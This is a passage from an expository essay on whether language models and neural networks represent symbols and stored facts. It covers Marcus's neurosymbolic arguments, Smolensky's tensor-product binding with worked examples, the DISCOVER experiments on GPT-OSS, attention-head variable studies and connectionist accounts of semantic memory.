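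In a 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus applied the same three ideas to language models. First, the equation y = 3x + 2 gives an answer for any x, even one that nobody has tried before. Second, "horse rides astronaut" should reliably mean something different from "astronaut rides horse". Third, a system needs something like a database to keep individuals apart from kinds. Marcus attributes hallucinations, the false statements that models make with apparent confidence, to the lack of such a database, and regards them as overgeneralisation. If he is right, a model's wrong answers about an individual should tend to be typical of that individual's kind. For example, a model might give London as the birthplace of a British actor who was born in Leeds.

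Marcus recommends neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic programs and, in some designs, explicit memory stores. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), he uses leaked source code to argue that Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code is such a system. The agent contains a 3,167-line component built largely around if-then rules with 486 branch points. Marcus credits this design, rather than larger models, for the agent's success, but showing this would require running the same language model with and without the rules. The rules also don't store concepts or facts, so they provide little evidence about what kind of semantic memory a model needs.

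Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University ran a controlled comparison of systems with and without a symbolic planner on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack one piece at a time. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, reports that a network with a planner solved the three-block version 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best network without one. On a four-block version that it had not seen before, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the plain networks never did. Marcus points out that the hybrid was built for this purpose. The test also measured planning, and a system with an excellent memory for facts could still plan badly.

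Other prominent researchers reject adding a hand-crafted symbolic element. Scientific American quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton as calling it "probably a mistake".

Marcus was more guarded on October 7, 2026, just after OpenAI published a large set of new mathematical results from an unreleased model. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or might just make clever use of synthetic data and Lean, a symbolic program that checks proofs, in a field where answers can be verified. Marcus complained that outsiders could not tell which was true because OpenAI had not disclosed the system's architecture, training or failure rate.

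### The "split-brain" experiments

*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang Zhang, July 2025) tries to explain why models fail at symbolic tasks. It describes a "computational split-brain syndrome", in which a model can state a principle but can't reliably carry it out. When asked directly, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o both said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, yet both could correctly explain how to compare decimals. Claude even used the same two numbers as an example in its explanation and compared them correctly.

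Zhang traces the syndrome to how models represent symbols, how they compute and how they learn from text. The experiments mostly used LLaMA2-7B, an older model with 7 billion parameters. Zhang argues that the embedding representing a token averages over all the token's uses. LLaMA2-7B continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", but "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal". Its embeddings for numbers also didn't follow numerical order. The embedding for "10" was closer to the one for "1" (a distance of 0.20) than to the one for "9" (0.55).

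These results are weaker than they look. Nothing in "9.11 is a" indicates that the writer means a number, so a date is a reasonable guess. LLaMA 2 splits numbers into single digits, and "10" may be close to "1" simply because it starts with the same token. Embeddings are also only the input, and later layers can use context to determine what "9.11" means.

Zhang argues that attention can only average the vectors it receives, so the MLP layers have to produce the answer to 43 × 78, which is 3354. Zhang thinks they do this from memorised patterns instead of a procedure. Zhang tested this on ten multiplications and ten additions by comparing the vector at each layer with the vector at the last layer. Similarity rose from about 0.07 to about 0.48 for both operations, which Zhang takes as evidence that the layers piece together stored patterns. But every layer adds its output to the same running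 vector, so a model that followed an exact procedure could show the same gradual rise.

The experiment most relevant to the "split-brain" claim used 250 arithmetic problems, 50 for each of five operations. Zhang wrote each one as an explanation of the method, as an equation such as 56 × 76 = 4256, and as a short story about a worker who makes 56 parts a day for 76 days. The model's vectors for the explanations formed their own cluster, while those for the equations and stories were closer to each other. Zhang concludes that the model learns to explain and to calculate through separate pathways.

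There are simpler interpretations. In Zhang's examples, the equation and the story both include the answer, but the explanation doesn't, and it uses different words from the other texts. To find out whether the model uses its knowledge of the method when it calculates, one would need to interfere with that knowledge, by ablation or patching, and see whether the calculations change.

Zhang extends the diagnosis to family relations, using other researchers' results. A summary table gives 79% accuracy for questions in one direction and 7% for the reverse, but these numbers come from different experiments. GPT-4 scored 79% when asked to name a celebrity's parent and 33% when asked to name the parent's famous child. The 7% is for models that were trained on invented facts and were almost perfect in the forward direction.

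### From a failure to a missing architecture

Even a clear failure at a task shows that a model's architecture is inadequate only if the same architecture would still fail with different training or with room to write out its steps. Some of the evidence in Zhang's paper suggests that it might not. When told that Alice has four sisters and one brother, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus often failed to work out that her brother has five sisters. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, can solve this puzzle, and Zhang places them within the same transformer framework. Zhang also cites a transformer with only 67 million parameters that learned from clean synthetic data to apply causal rules and outperformed models with billions of parameters.

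Zhang replies that written steps work around the limits without removing them. That is a fair point about what a model can do in a single pass, but it is narrower than the claim about transformers in general. People also use written steps to multiply 742 by 89, and few would conclude that they lack the concept of multiplication.

Low scores in comparisons with symbolic systems also don't prove that language models lack machinery for rules, because a system designed to learn rules can score poorly too. Zhang cites tests in which large language models scored at most 49% at identifying uncles, while a Differentiable Logic Machine, a small network designed to learn logical rules, scored 85%. On a more complex uncle relation, the language models scored up to 48% and the logic machine only 55%.

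A mathematical proof would be stronger evidence, because it can rule out every possible setting of the weights. Zhang cites a proof by Peng and colleagues that a transformer layer can't compose functions over large enough sets, as in finding someone's grandparent from a list of parents. But Zhang also mistakenly claims that exact multiplication is impossible in a single pass, because it lies outside TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Computer scientists showed in the 1980s that such circuits can multiply two whole numbers. A transformer may still fail to multiply because training didn't find suitable weights.

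Later results can also undermine conclusions drawn from failures. Marcus (2023), in *Math is hard*, discussed a model with 2 billion parameters that still made multiplication errors after training on 50 million arithmetic records. He concluded in the subtitle that language models "still don’t truly understand multiplication", however much data they get. A language model has since found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem that had been open for almost 90 years, as *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* recounts. It is hard to see how a system with no capacity for symbolic work could do that, although the result doesn't show whether the model has anything like internal variables.

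A more informative test would keep the rule and the number of steps fixed and change only the names. A system with true variables should do as well with "muffelet" as with "dog", but one that relies on associations should do worse with the made-up word.

### What the critics should expect to find

The critics' position leads to different predictions for the five marks of an explicit memory:

1. **A unit of its own.** Researchers should find no component that serves just one concept or fact. Removing whatever supports one fact should damage others.
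2. **The same fact however someone asks.** Recall should depend on the wording and direction of the training text. A model that can name someone's mother should often fail to name the mother's child.
3. **Changes that carry through.** After an edit, the model should repeat the new fact but keep drawing conclusions from the old one. Some unrelated facts should change by accident.
4. **Inference by rule.** Accuracy should drop with unfamiliar names and unusual combinations, even when the rule is the same. Models should also break rules that they can state correctly.
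5. **A tie to the world.** The argument makes no prediction here, because it concerns how representations are built.

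## The case that vectors already carry symbolic structure

The main reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn is that a vector can have reusable parts even if they aren't visible in its list of numbers. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990), which grew out of a response to their argument, showed how to build such vectors by hand. Researchers have since found that networks trained on ordinary tasks often learn vectors of nearly this form.

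### Binding a word to a role

Smolensky's method treats a structure as a set of pairs, each made up of a filler, such as a word, and a role, such as the word's position. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the role of chaser and "dogs" fills the role of chased.

Every filler and every role gets a vector. We can keep the earlier vectors for "cats", (3, 1), and "dogs", (1, 2), and choose (1, 0) for the chaser and (1, 1) for the chased. To bind a word to its role, multiply each number in the word's vector by each number in the role's vector. The result is their outer product, written ⊗, a grid with one row for each number in the filler and one column for each number in the role. The sum of the grids represents the sentence:

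$$\text{cats}\otimes\text{chaser}+\text{dogs}\otimes\text{chased}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\3&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Swapping the words gives a different grid:

$$\text{dogs}\otimes\text{chaser}+\text{cats}\otimes\text{chased}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

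Getting a word back out is called unbinding. To find the chaser, we use the vector (1, −1), because its dot product is 1 with the chaser role and 0 with the chased role. Its dot products with the two rows of the first grid are 4 − 1 = 3 and 3 − 2 = 1, which gives (3, 1), or "cats". With the second grid it gives (1, 2), or "dogs". The same vector would recover any chaser, including a muffelet, which is what the critics require of a variable.

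Smolensky proved that unbinding is exact if the role vectors in the structure are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. When role vectors have two numbers each, at most two roles can meet this condition. If we gave the verb a third role with the vector (2, 1), the sum of the other two, no unbinding vector could pick out the verb, because any vector that gives 0 for the chaser and the chased also gives 0 for the verb.

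A simpler procedure unbinds with the role vector itself. It recovers the right word, apart from its scale, only if the roles are perpendicular. Otherwise the result also includes other words, each in proportion to how much its role overlaps with the one used to unbind. In our example, unbinding the first grid with (1, 0) gives (4, 3), an equal mixture of "cats" and "dogs".

The method can therefore represent symbols exactly, but Smolensky did not want networks that merely imitate symbolic programs, because he expected such networks to be just as brittle. He hoped a network could represent a sentence's structure while still processing it by weighing many soft constraints at once.

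### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

Smolensky's construction shows that vectors can carry symbolic structure, but it leaves open whether trained networks use them this way. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) ran an early test on recurrent networks, which read a text one item at a time. Networks trained to repeat lists of digits mostly fitted the theory very well, but four models trained on natural sentences did not. The vectors of those four models looked largely like a "bag of words", which records the words in a sentence but not their arrangement.

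In August 2026, Thomas McCoy, Paul Soulos, Tal Linzen and Smolensky reported much stronger results for modern language models in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. Their method, DISCOVER, has four steps:

1. Choose a set of roles that the network might be using, such as first, second and third in a list.
2. Fit an equation that builds a vector from fillers and roles, adjusting it until its output is as close as possible to the network's own vectors.
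3. Put the equation's vectors in place of the network's vectors, without retraining the network.
4. Count how often the network still gives the right answer.

The equation is Smolensky's sum with one addition:

$$h = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b.$$

Here $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the vectors for filler $i$ and its role. The weights $W$ and the constant vector $b$ stretch, rotate and shift the result to fit the network's space. Without them, the equation would fail on a network that had the right structure but arranged its numbers differently.

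McCoy and his colleagues first tried this on small networks that reversed lists of letters. When the roles recorded each letter's distance from both ends of the list, the networks scored at least 99.98% with the substitute vectors in all ten runs. Counting only from the left worked poorly, even though it is a sensible way to record a list, so the equation can't fit just any set of vectors. More roles didn't guarantee a better fit. A scheme with 729 roles, based on each letter's neighbours, always did worse than the two-ended scheme, which had 21.

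They then studied seven language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Llama-3.1-8b, OLMo-2-13B, Pythia-12b and Qwen3-14b. For each one, they took the vector at the full stop after a sentence or list and trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding words from it. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the network reconstructed the words perfectly from both the model's own vectors and the equation's vectors.

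For more complex sentences, the reader often did better with the equation's vectors than with the model's own. It reconstructed 71% of the sentences exactly from the middle-layer vectors of GPT-OSS, and 96% from the equation's vectors. According to the researchers, the model's vectors have the right structure but contain noise, which the equation removes. However, the equation is given the correct words and positions, so it may also restore information that the model has lost. Roles based on word order also fitted the model's vectors much better than roles based on grammar.

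### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

Reconstruction shows what a new network can read from a vector, but not what the language model uses. McCoy and his colleagues therefore ran GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language.

| Domain | Example | Accuracy with the model's own vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 is −11 | Above 96% |
| Logic | No polite agents are painters, and all gamblers are painters, so no gamblers are polite agents | 76% |
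| Code | A function that adds Q to the front of the list S, M, V returns Q, S, M, V | Above 96% |
| Language: active to passive | "The spy helped the poet" becomes "The poet was helped by the spy" | 94% |
| Language: past to present | "The detective recognized the poet" becomes "The detective recognizes the poet" | Above 96% |
| Language: statement to question | "The professor would visit the musician" becomes "Would the professor visit the musician?" | Above 96% |

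They replaced the model's vectors at every position in the problem, across all 25 layers, and left unchanged only those for the instructions and worked examples shared by all problems. Average accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the original on every task, with the largest gap in arithmetic.

In the best-fitting equation, the vector at each position combines that position's word with all the earlier ones, using roles specific to the task. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector at "helped" combines "The", "spy" and "helped", each with its own grammatical role. Equations that included only the word at each position fit worse. Roles based on word order fit nearly as well as grammatical roles on the three language tasks.

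These results describe how the model represents a problem and provide little evidence about how it solves one. The substitute vectors are sums of separate contributions from each number in 7 + −6 × 3. Such a sum can't contain the product of −6 and 3, so GPT-OSS must have done the multiplication itself after receiving the substitutes.

If the model really uses these parts, changing one of them should change its answer in a predictable way. Take "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". The researchers subtract the equation's vector for "clever" as an adjective describing the subject, then add its vector for "clever" as an adjective describing the object:

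$$h' = h - W(\text{clever}\otimes\text{subject adjective}) + W(\text{clever}\otimes\text{object adjective}).$$

The model then behaves as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Later positions also carry information about "clever", so this kind of edit has to change them too. Changing only the vectors at the edited word's position worked almost as well for replacing one word with another, but much less well for moving a word to a new role.

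Across 31 types of edit, GPT-OSS gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. In arithmetic, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. In the tense-changing task, moving a relative clause, such as "who helped the doctor", from the object to the subject worked 95.8% of the time.

An edit that moves a word might change only its position in the sentence, not its grammatical role. To test this, the researchers paired edits that each moved an adjective from fifth to eighth place, but between different grammatical roles. They then applied each edit to the sentence meant for the other. If only word order mattered, the edits would be interchangeable. In one set of passive sentences, the matching edits worked 100% and 94% of the time, while the mismatched ones almost never worked. The difference was smaller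 in some sentences with relative clauses, where mismatched edits worked up to 61% of the time. GPT-OSS evidently represents grammatical roles, though not always separately from word order.

### Pairs that the equation had never seen

A model with a separate, unrelated vector for every pairing, such as "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object", might still produce all these results. It would have to learn each pairing separately, so it would not count as systematic.

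To rule this out, McCoy and his colleagues withheld some pairings when they fitted the equation. The fitting data might include "scientist" in other positions and other nouns as the subject, but never "scientist" as the subject. They then used the equation to predict the vector for the missing pairing. If the vectors for different pairings were unrelated, the best strategy would be to guess which leftover word belongs in which empty position, which would be right half the time with two unseen pairings and one time in six with three.

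The equation did far better than this on five of the six tasks. Accuracy was 94% for logic and about 100% for code and the three language tasks, measured on the examples with two unseen pairings that the researchers used to tune the fit. For arithmetic it was 43%, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers also tried the method on a network in which they had deliberately given the pairings unrelated vectors. The equation worked on the pairings used to fit it but failed on new ones, so the test can detect a lack of systematic structure.

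However, these pairings were new only to the equation. GPT-OSS was presumably trained on many sentences with "scientist" as the subject. The test shows that the model organises familiar combinations systematically, but not that it can handle combinations absent from its training data.

McCoy and his colleagues raise this problem themselves. In an earlier study, Najoung Kim and Linzen trained networks to translate sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks that had only seen "hedgehog" as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. This may be because training creates systematic vectors only for the combinations it includes. Similarly, the word embedding for "queen" may end up where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" would put it, but if "queen" never occurs in the training text, training won't move its vector there. Systematicity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense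 requires handling new combinations too.

The method has other limits. The researchers have to guess the roles in advance. A successful fit doesn't prove that the model uses exactly those roles, because an equation can include distinctions that the model ignores. Several other proposals for binding symbols in vectors are special cases of the same equation, so a good fit doesn't distinguish between them. The researchers also don't explain how the model builds its vectors. All six tasks have strict rules that a short conventional program could follow, unlike most uses of language.

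They conclude that networks are almost, but not quite, symbol systems, a position Smolensky has called limitivism. The average success rate of 90.3% for edits fits this view, since a program that moved the word "clever" from one field of a record to another would succeed every time.

### Variables in attention heads

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for components that operate on variables. They gave Llama3-70B prompts made of randomly chosen words arranged in the pattern ABA or ABB. For example, a prompt might contain "lamp cloud lamp", then "fork river fork", then "stone apple". The right continuation is "stone", because the examples follow ABA. Knowing which words usually go together didn't help, since the words were random. The model got 95% right.

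Attention in a transformer layer consists of many separate units called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Yang and colleagues found three kinds that seem to work in sequence:

- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, compare the words within an example. At the second "lamp", they look back to the first "lamp" and mainly copy its position instead of its identity. The result represents the variable A.
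- **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, look at how the earlier examples ended and predict that A comes next.
- **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, find the word that A stands for in the unfinished example and copy it, producing "stone".

To test the first two kinds of head, the researchers patched activity between prompts in which the same word played different roles. For example, "lamp" ends both "lamp cloud lamp" and "cloud lamp lamp", but as A in one and B in the other. Copying the output of the relevant heads from one prompt into the other pushed the model towards the answer that fit the first prompt's pattern. Since the final word was the same in both, the heads must have carried information about its role. To test the retrieval heads, they kept the pattern the same and swapped the words in the unfinished example.

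In a further test, they switched off more and more heads of each kind, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. They had to switch off nearly all the other heads in the same layers to get the same effect. This is good evidence that the model needs these heads, although both tests used only small sets of prompts that the model could already complete.

The variables weren't perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head also contained traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the process as an approximation of symbol processing. The test comes close to what the critics ask for, since the rule stays the same while the words change, but the words were already in the model's vocabulary.

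### When training produces variables

A model can also get the right answers without any variables. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on similar patterns. To check for a variable, they changed the vector at the end of an example from the average for A to the average for B and measured the flip rate, the proportion of answers that switched to the one for the other pattern.

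The variety of the training data made most of the difference:

| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 different examples | Near 0% |
| 100,000 or more different examples | 100% |
| 100 words and 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 words and 10 rules | 95% |
| 500 words or more and 2 rules | Close to 100% |

In another experiment, Li and Webb always used half the words as A and the other half as B. Models trained this way scored almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, yet their flip rate was near zero. They had learned which words went with which role. When the roles were reversed, the models with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, but those with larger vocabularies still did well.

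Some of the models with small vocabularies did develop variables after much longer training. High accuracy on familiar material therefore doesn't show whether a model follows a rule, and whether it does can change during training.

The architecture mattered little. Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for symbols, such as the separation of queries, keys and values, and the flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher. Even plain multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention, developed similar variables. This weakens the claim that a network needs built-in machinery for rules, but it also supports the critics' point that nothing in the design guarantees that it will learn them.

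The small transformers had heads like those that extract variables in Llama, but they completed the pattern differently. Llama used two further kinds of head, while the small models rotated their vectors so that the right word was where the output layer could read it. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, found even more variation in networks trained on number tasks. Recurrent networks developed graded variables that worked somewhat like a running count, but shallow transformers learned very different solutions. The match with a symbolic algorithm was sometimes very close, sometimes approximate, and sometimes absent.

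In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) designed a language for symbolic programs and wrote compilers that turn those programs into transformers. The language can express any computation an ordinary computer can perform. The compiled transformers show that the architecture can process symbols in principle. Smolensky and colleagues point out that they don't show that training would find such weights, because the compilers set them directly.

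### From the sentence to the stored fact

All of this evidence about language models concerns text in the current prompt. The edited "clever" belongs to one sentence, and "stone" stands for A only until the prompt ends. If someone tells a model, "In this story, the capital of Italy is Milan," and then asks for the capital, the model may bind "Milan" to the role of capital and answer correctly. Its weights don't change, so in a new conversation it will answer "Rome" again. Similarly, the values a computer program is working on are separate from the records in a database.

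A filler vector resembles a node in one respect. "France" contributes the same vector $f$ whether it is the subject or the object, just as Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted "Mary" to be the same symbol in both of their sentences. But a node for France also has a link to Paris. A good approximation of "The spy visited France" doesn't require the model to encode the capital of France, or to store that fact in a separate unit.

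Smolensky's arithmetic also shows why structure that works for one fact may not work for many. Suppose we store two facts in one grid, using the roles of country and capital:

$$\text{France}\otimes\text{country}+\text{Paris}\otimes\text{capital}+\text{Italy}\otimes\text{country}+\text{Rome}\otimes\text{capital}.$$

The total would be exactly the same if Rome were the capital of France and Paris the capital of Italy. Smolensky pointed out this problem using pairs of letters. One solution is to let one member of each pair serve as the role for the other:

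$$\text{Paris}\otimes\text{France}+\text{Rome}\otimes\text{Italy}.$$

The grid of weights stores facts as this same sum of values multiplied by keys, where each value is a filler and its key is the role. Looking up a fact by its key is the simpler form of unbinding, and the interference that mixed some of Rome into the answer for France is the leakage Smolensky described.

The same mathematics can therefore describe both a sentence that a model is reading and a memory in its weights, but the evidence for each is separate. McCoy and his colleagues fitted their equation to the vectors that a prompt produces and did not look for facts in the weights. The patterns that Yang and colleagues gave the model likewise contained everything it needed to complete them. Their results support inference by rule, the fourth mark of an explicit memory, when the material is in the prompt. They don't test whether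 the model can use a stored fact as a step in such an inference, or whether changing one stored fact changes what the model infers from it.

The closest link between vectors and symbolic structure is the geometric memory that Ravfogel and colleagues proposed, in which France's vector has separate components for its capital, language and continent. In Smolensky's terms, each relation, such as capital, would be a role, and its answer, such as Paris, would be a filler. Their only evidence for this in large pretrained models comes from probes, and DISCOVER could provide a stronger test. Researchers could fit DISCOVER's equation to a large model's vector for "France", using facts that the prompt doesn't mention, then replace "Paris" with "Lyon" in the role of capital. If the model then named Lyon as the capital but still gave the right language and continent, that would be evidence of symbolic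 structure in its memory of France.

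## The case that graded patterns are enough

Connectionists, whom Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against in 1988, explain thinking with networks of simple units whose connections change with experience. They don't think a memory needs exact symbols. In their view, people hold general knowledge in overlapping patterns without sharp boundaries, and a machine that does the same lacks nothing essential.

### Typical birds and failing memories

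Collins and Quillian's hierarchy implies that people should confirm "A chicken is a bird" faster than "A chicken is an animal", which is one link further up, but people do the reverse. They also confirm "A robin is a bird" faster than "A chicken is a bird", although both need only one link. Their speed depends on how typical the example is. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch had people rate typicality directly, and they judged an orange to be a much better example of a fruit than a squash. A plain "is a" link can't record this difference, because it is either present or absent. Collins and Elizabeth Loftus gave the links different strengths in 1975, which helps, but much of the explanation then depends on those graded strengths.

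Brain disease provides a second kind of evidence. Semantic dementia wastes the front of the temporal lobes and gradually destroys knowledge of concepts. Elizabeth Warrington described three probable cases in 1975. According to *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology*, these patients lost specific features of meaning before general ones, while their memory for events survived. John Hodges and colleagues followed a patient known as JL, who named the same drawings of birds at three points in the illness:

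| Drawing | September 1991 | March 1992 | March 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Chicken | Chicken | Animal |
| Swan | Swan | Bird | Animal |
| Ostrich | Swan | Bird | Animal |
| Eagle | Duck | Bird | Horse |
| Peacock | Duck | Bird | Vehicle |

*Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* reports that patients lose knowledge of properties in the same order, often forgetting that a camel has a hump while still knowing that it has a mouth. Warrington explained this as decay from the bottom of Quillian's hierarchy upward. But the hierarchy stores the hump at "camel" and the mouth further up, so a disease that weakened links at random should make patients forget the mouth first. Patients also add features that don't belong. One copied a drawing of a swan correctly while looking at it, then drew it from memory ten seconds later with four legs.

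### How a network learns "canary" and "robin"

Around 1990 David Rumelhart trained a small network on the facts in a hierarchy like Quillian's. It had an input unit for each of eight living things, including the canary, the robin and the pine, and one for each of the relations "is a", "is", "can" and "has". Given "canary" and "can", it had to switch on the output units for "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". Between the input and output units, each living thing produced a pattern over eight shared units, and these patterns were random at first.

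Most of the correct answers about robins and canaries are the same, so training made their patterns similar. The patterns for plants and animals separated first, then those for birds and fish and for trees and flowers, and finally those for the canary and the robin. *Précis of Semantic Cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2008) summarises their theory of human semantic memory, which they built on this model.

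The four-number codes used earlier show why overlap matters. The robin was (2, 2, 0, 0), the canary (3, 1, 1, −1) and the shark (0, 0, 2, 2). Suppose a network learns that canaries have hollow bones by adding a multiple of the canary's pattern to an output unit's weights, which start at zero, until the canary scores 1. The weights are then

$$w = \tfrac{1}{12}(3,\,1,\,1,\,-1), \qquad w\cdot\text{canary}=1,\quad w\cdot\text{robin}=\tfrac{8}{12}\approx 0.67,\quad w\cdot\text{shark}=0.$$

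The network now partly generalises hollow bones to robins too, but not to sharks. With a separate unit for each animal, the robin would have scored 0. A knowledge graph can produce the same result, but only if someone stores the property at "bird" or adds a rule for generalising.

The same overlap causes an error when the property is "yellow", since the robin again scores 0.67. If the network now trains only on the robin until its score is 0, the canary's score falls from 1 to 0.33. If it trains on both birds in turn, the weights settle at (1, −1, 1, −1)/4, which is the "yellow" pattern divided by four, and both answers are right. Connectionists call the damage from one-sided training catastrophic interference. McClelland and two colleagues argued in 1995 that the brain avoids it by using two systems, a hippocampus that records new experiences quickly and a cortex that absorbs them slowly,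 mixed with older ones. So even in the connectionist account, memory needs more than slowly changing weights.

Rumelhart's network also generalised to new animals. When he added a "sparrow" unit and taught the network only that a sparrow is a bird, an animal and a living thing, it gave high scores to "can fly" and "has feathers", and middling scores to properties on which birds differ. When Rogers and McClelland added noise to the patterns, the network lost "canaries can sing" before "canaries can grow". It also began to attribute leaves instead of needles to pines, an error similar to that of a patient who attributes four legs to a swan.

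This is impressive for so small a model, but Rumelhart supplied much of the structure in advance. Each animal and each relation had its own input unit, and the facts were already sorted into subject, relation and answer. The network shows that graded patterns can perform the function of inheritance, but not how a learner could pick out a concept such as the canary from a stream of text.

### Are a language model's concepts graded in the same way?

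Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 language models with the classic ratings by Rosch and others, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They grouped the items by their vectors and measured the overlap with human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. People also rate some items as more typical of a category than others, so if a model's vectors capture typicality, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2.

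*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used a different method and got a more favorable result. It took its vectors from a model that had first been given worked examples. With 72 examples, the similarity between two concepts' vectors correlated at about 0.78 with human ratings. The two studies measured different things, and Shani and colleagues got their typicality figures largely from input embeddings, which context has not yet affected. Language models clearly have graded concepts, but whether the grading matches ours depends on which vectors are examined, so evidence from human memory doesn't automatically apply to them.

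### Symbols as tools

*Schemata and Sequential Thought* (Rumelhart, Smolensky, McClelland and Hinton, 1986) explains how minds that run on graded patterns could do algebra. Few people can look at 343 × 822 and see the product, but most can write one number under the other, see that 2 times 3 is 6, write down the 6 and look again. Each step is easy pattern recognition, and the intermediate results stay on the page. With practice, people can imagine the page and do simple cases in their heads. On this view, symbols begin as marks outside the mind, and symbolic thought imitates working with those marks.

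In August 2026 the cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen extended the argument to language models in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*. Lampinen holds that people learn formal reasoning with effort, rely on written symbols while they learn, and come to internalise approximations of them. Language models do the same when they write out equations or run programs, and Lampinen interprets their recent mathematical results this way. In this account, a proof-checking program is a tool for the model, as it is for a mathematician, and the model's intuition identifies promising steps.

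Lampinen presents evidence that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed. Adults taught something new may follow the systematic pattern only 70–90% of the time, and even professional mathematicians publish errors. In one of Lampinen's early studies, people worked through examples of cyclic groups, which behave like clock arithmetic, then scored near chance on questions about the general rules.

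These failures don't settle whether the mind has built-in symbols. A symbol-processing mind with a poor working memory would also make mistakes, and linguists have long explained our trouble with deeply nested sentences in that way. But the argument does remove one reason for insisting on built-in symbols, which is that people are too reliable to manage without them. Lampinen goes further and treats being a symbol as a matter of degree. *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that a mark is a symbol only for an interpreter who takes it to stand for something, and that interpreters vary in how they do so.

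### Symbols as a description of the problem

Psychologists inferred symbols in the mind from three abilities: combining known parts in new ways, producing endless new sentences, and learning from few examples. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks now have all three to a comparable degree, so the abilities alone no longer prove that a mind contains symbols.

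Even GPT-2, a model from 2019, produced text in which about 67% of sentences had a grammatical structure absent from its training data. The strongest evidence for fast learning comes from meta-learning, in which a network trains on thousands of small tasks, each with its own examples and test. The network learns how to generalise from a handful of examples, and can then pick up a new rule-governed language from a few samples.

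Griffiths and his co-authors still give symbols a role. They borrow the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the procedure it uses. The rules of arithmetic determine the right answer to 7 + −6 × 3, however a person or network works it out. Symbols may describe the problem exactly while the procedure only approximates the symbolic rules.

Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their case. The networks that show these abilities trained on language, computer code and mathematics, which are all products of symbolic systems. They also needed trillions of words, while a child needs perhaps 10 million to 100 million. And similar behaviour can show only that the procedure might lack symbols. Griffiths and colleagues asked for evidence from inside networks, and one of them, McCoy, has since supplied some with the word-and-role equation that could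 replace GPT-OSS's own vectors. That result supports a procedure closer to symbols than many connectionists expected, at least for text in the prompt.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

Philosophers use the term "tacit knowledge" for something between a stored rule and a mere habit of giving right answers. Martin Davies argued in 1990 that a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule is not written down in it but describes a structure that causes the system's behaviour. Budding (2025) applies this idea to language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*

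Two models might both place the Eiffel Tower in Paris however the question is worded, one by memorising each wording separately and the other by passing every wording through the same internal process. Even though their answers match, an intervention can distinguish them, because altering the shared process changes all the answers together, while altering one memorised question-answer pair changes only that answer. Davies requires such a common cause. He also requires the inputs and outputs to mean something, and inputs with related meanings to share a property that sends them to the same process.

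Davies thought that networks fail the last requirement, because "coffee" produces one pattern in "drinking coffee" and another in "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns need only be close together. This reply could be stronger for transformers, since the embedding table gives the token the same vector in both phrases and the patterns diverge only in later layers. But the patterns for the Brandenburg Gate and the Eiffel Tower are also close, so a process that treats similar patterns alike may treat these two alike when it shouldn't.

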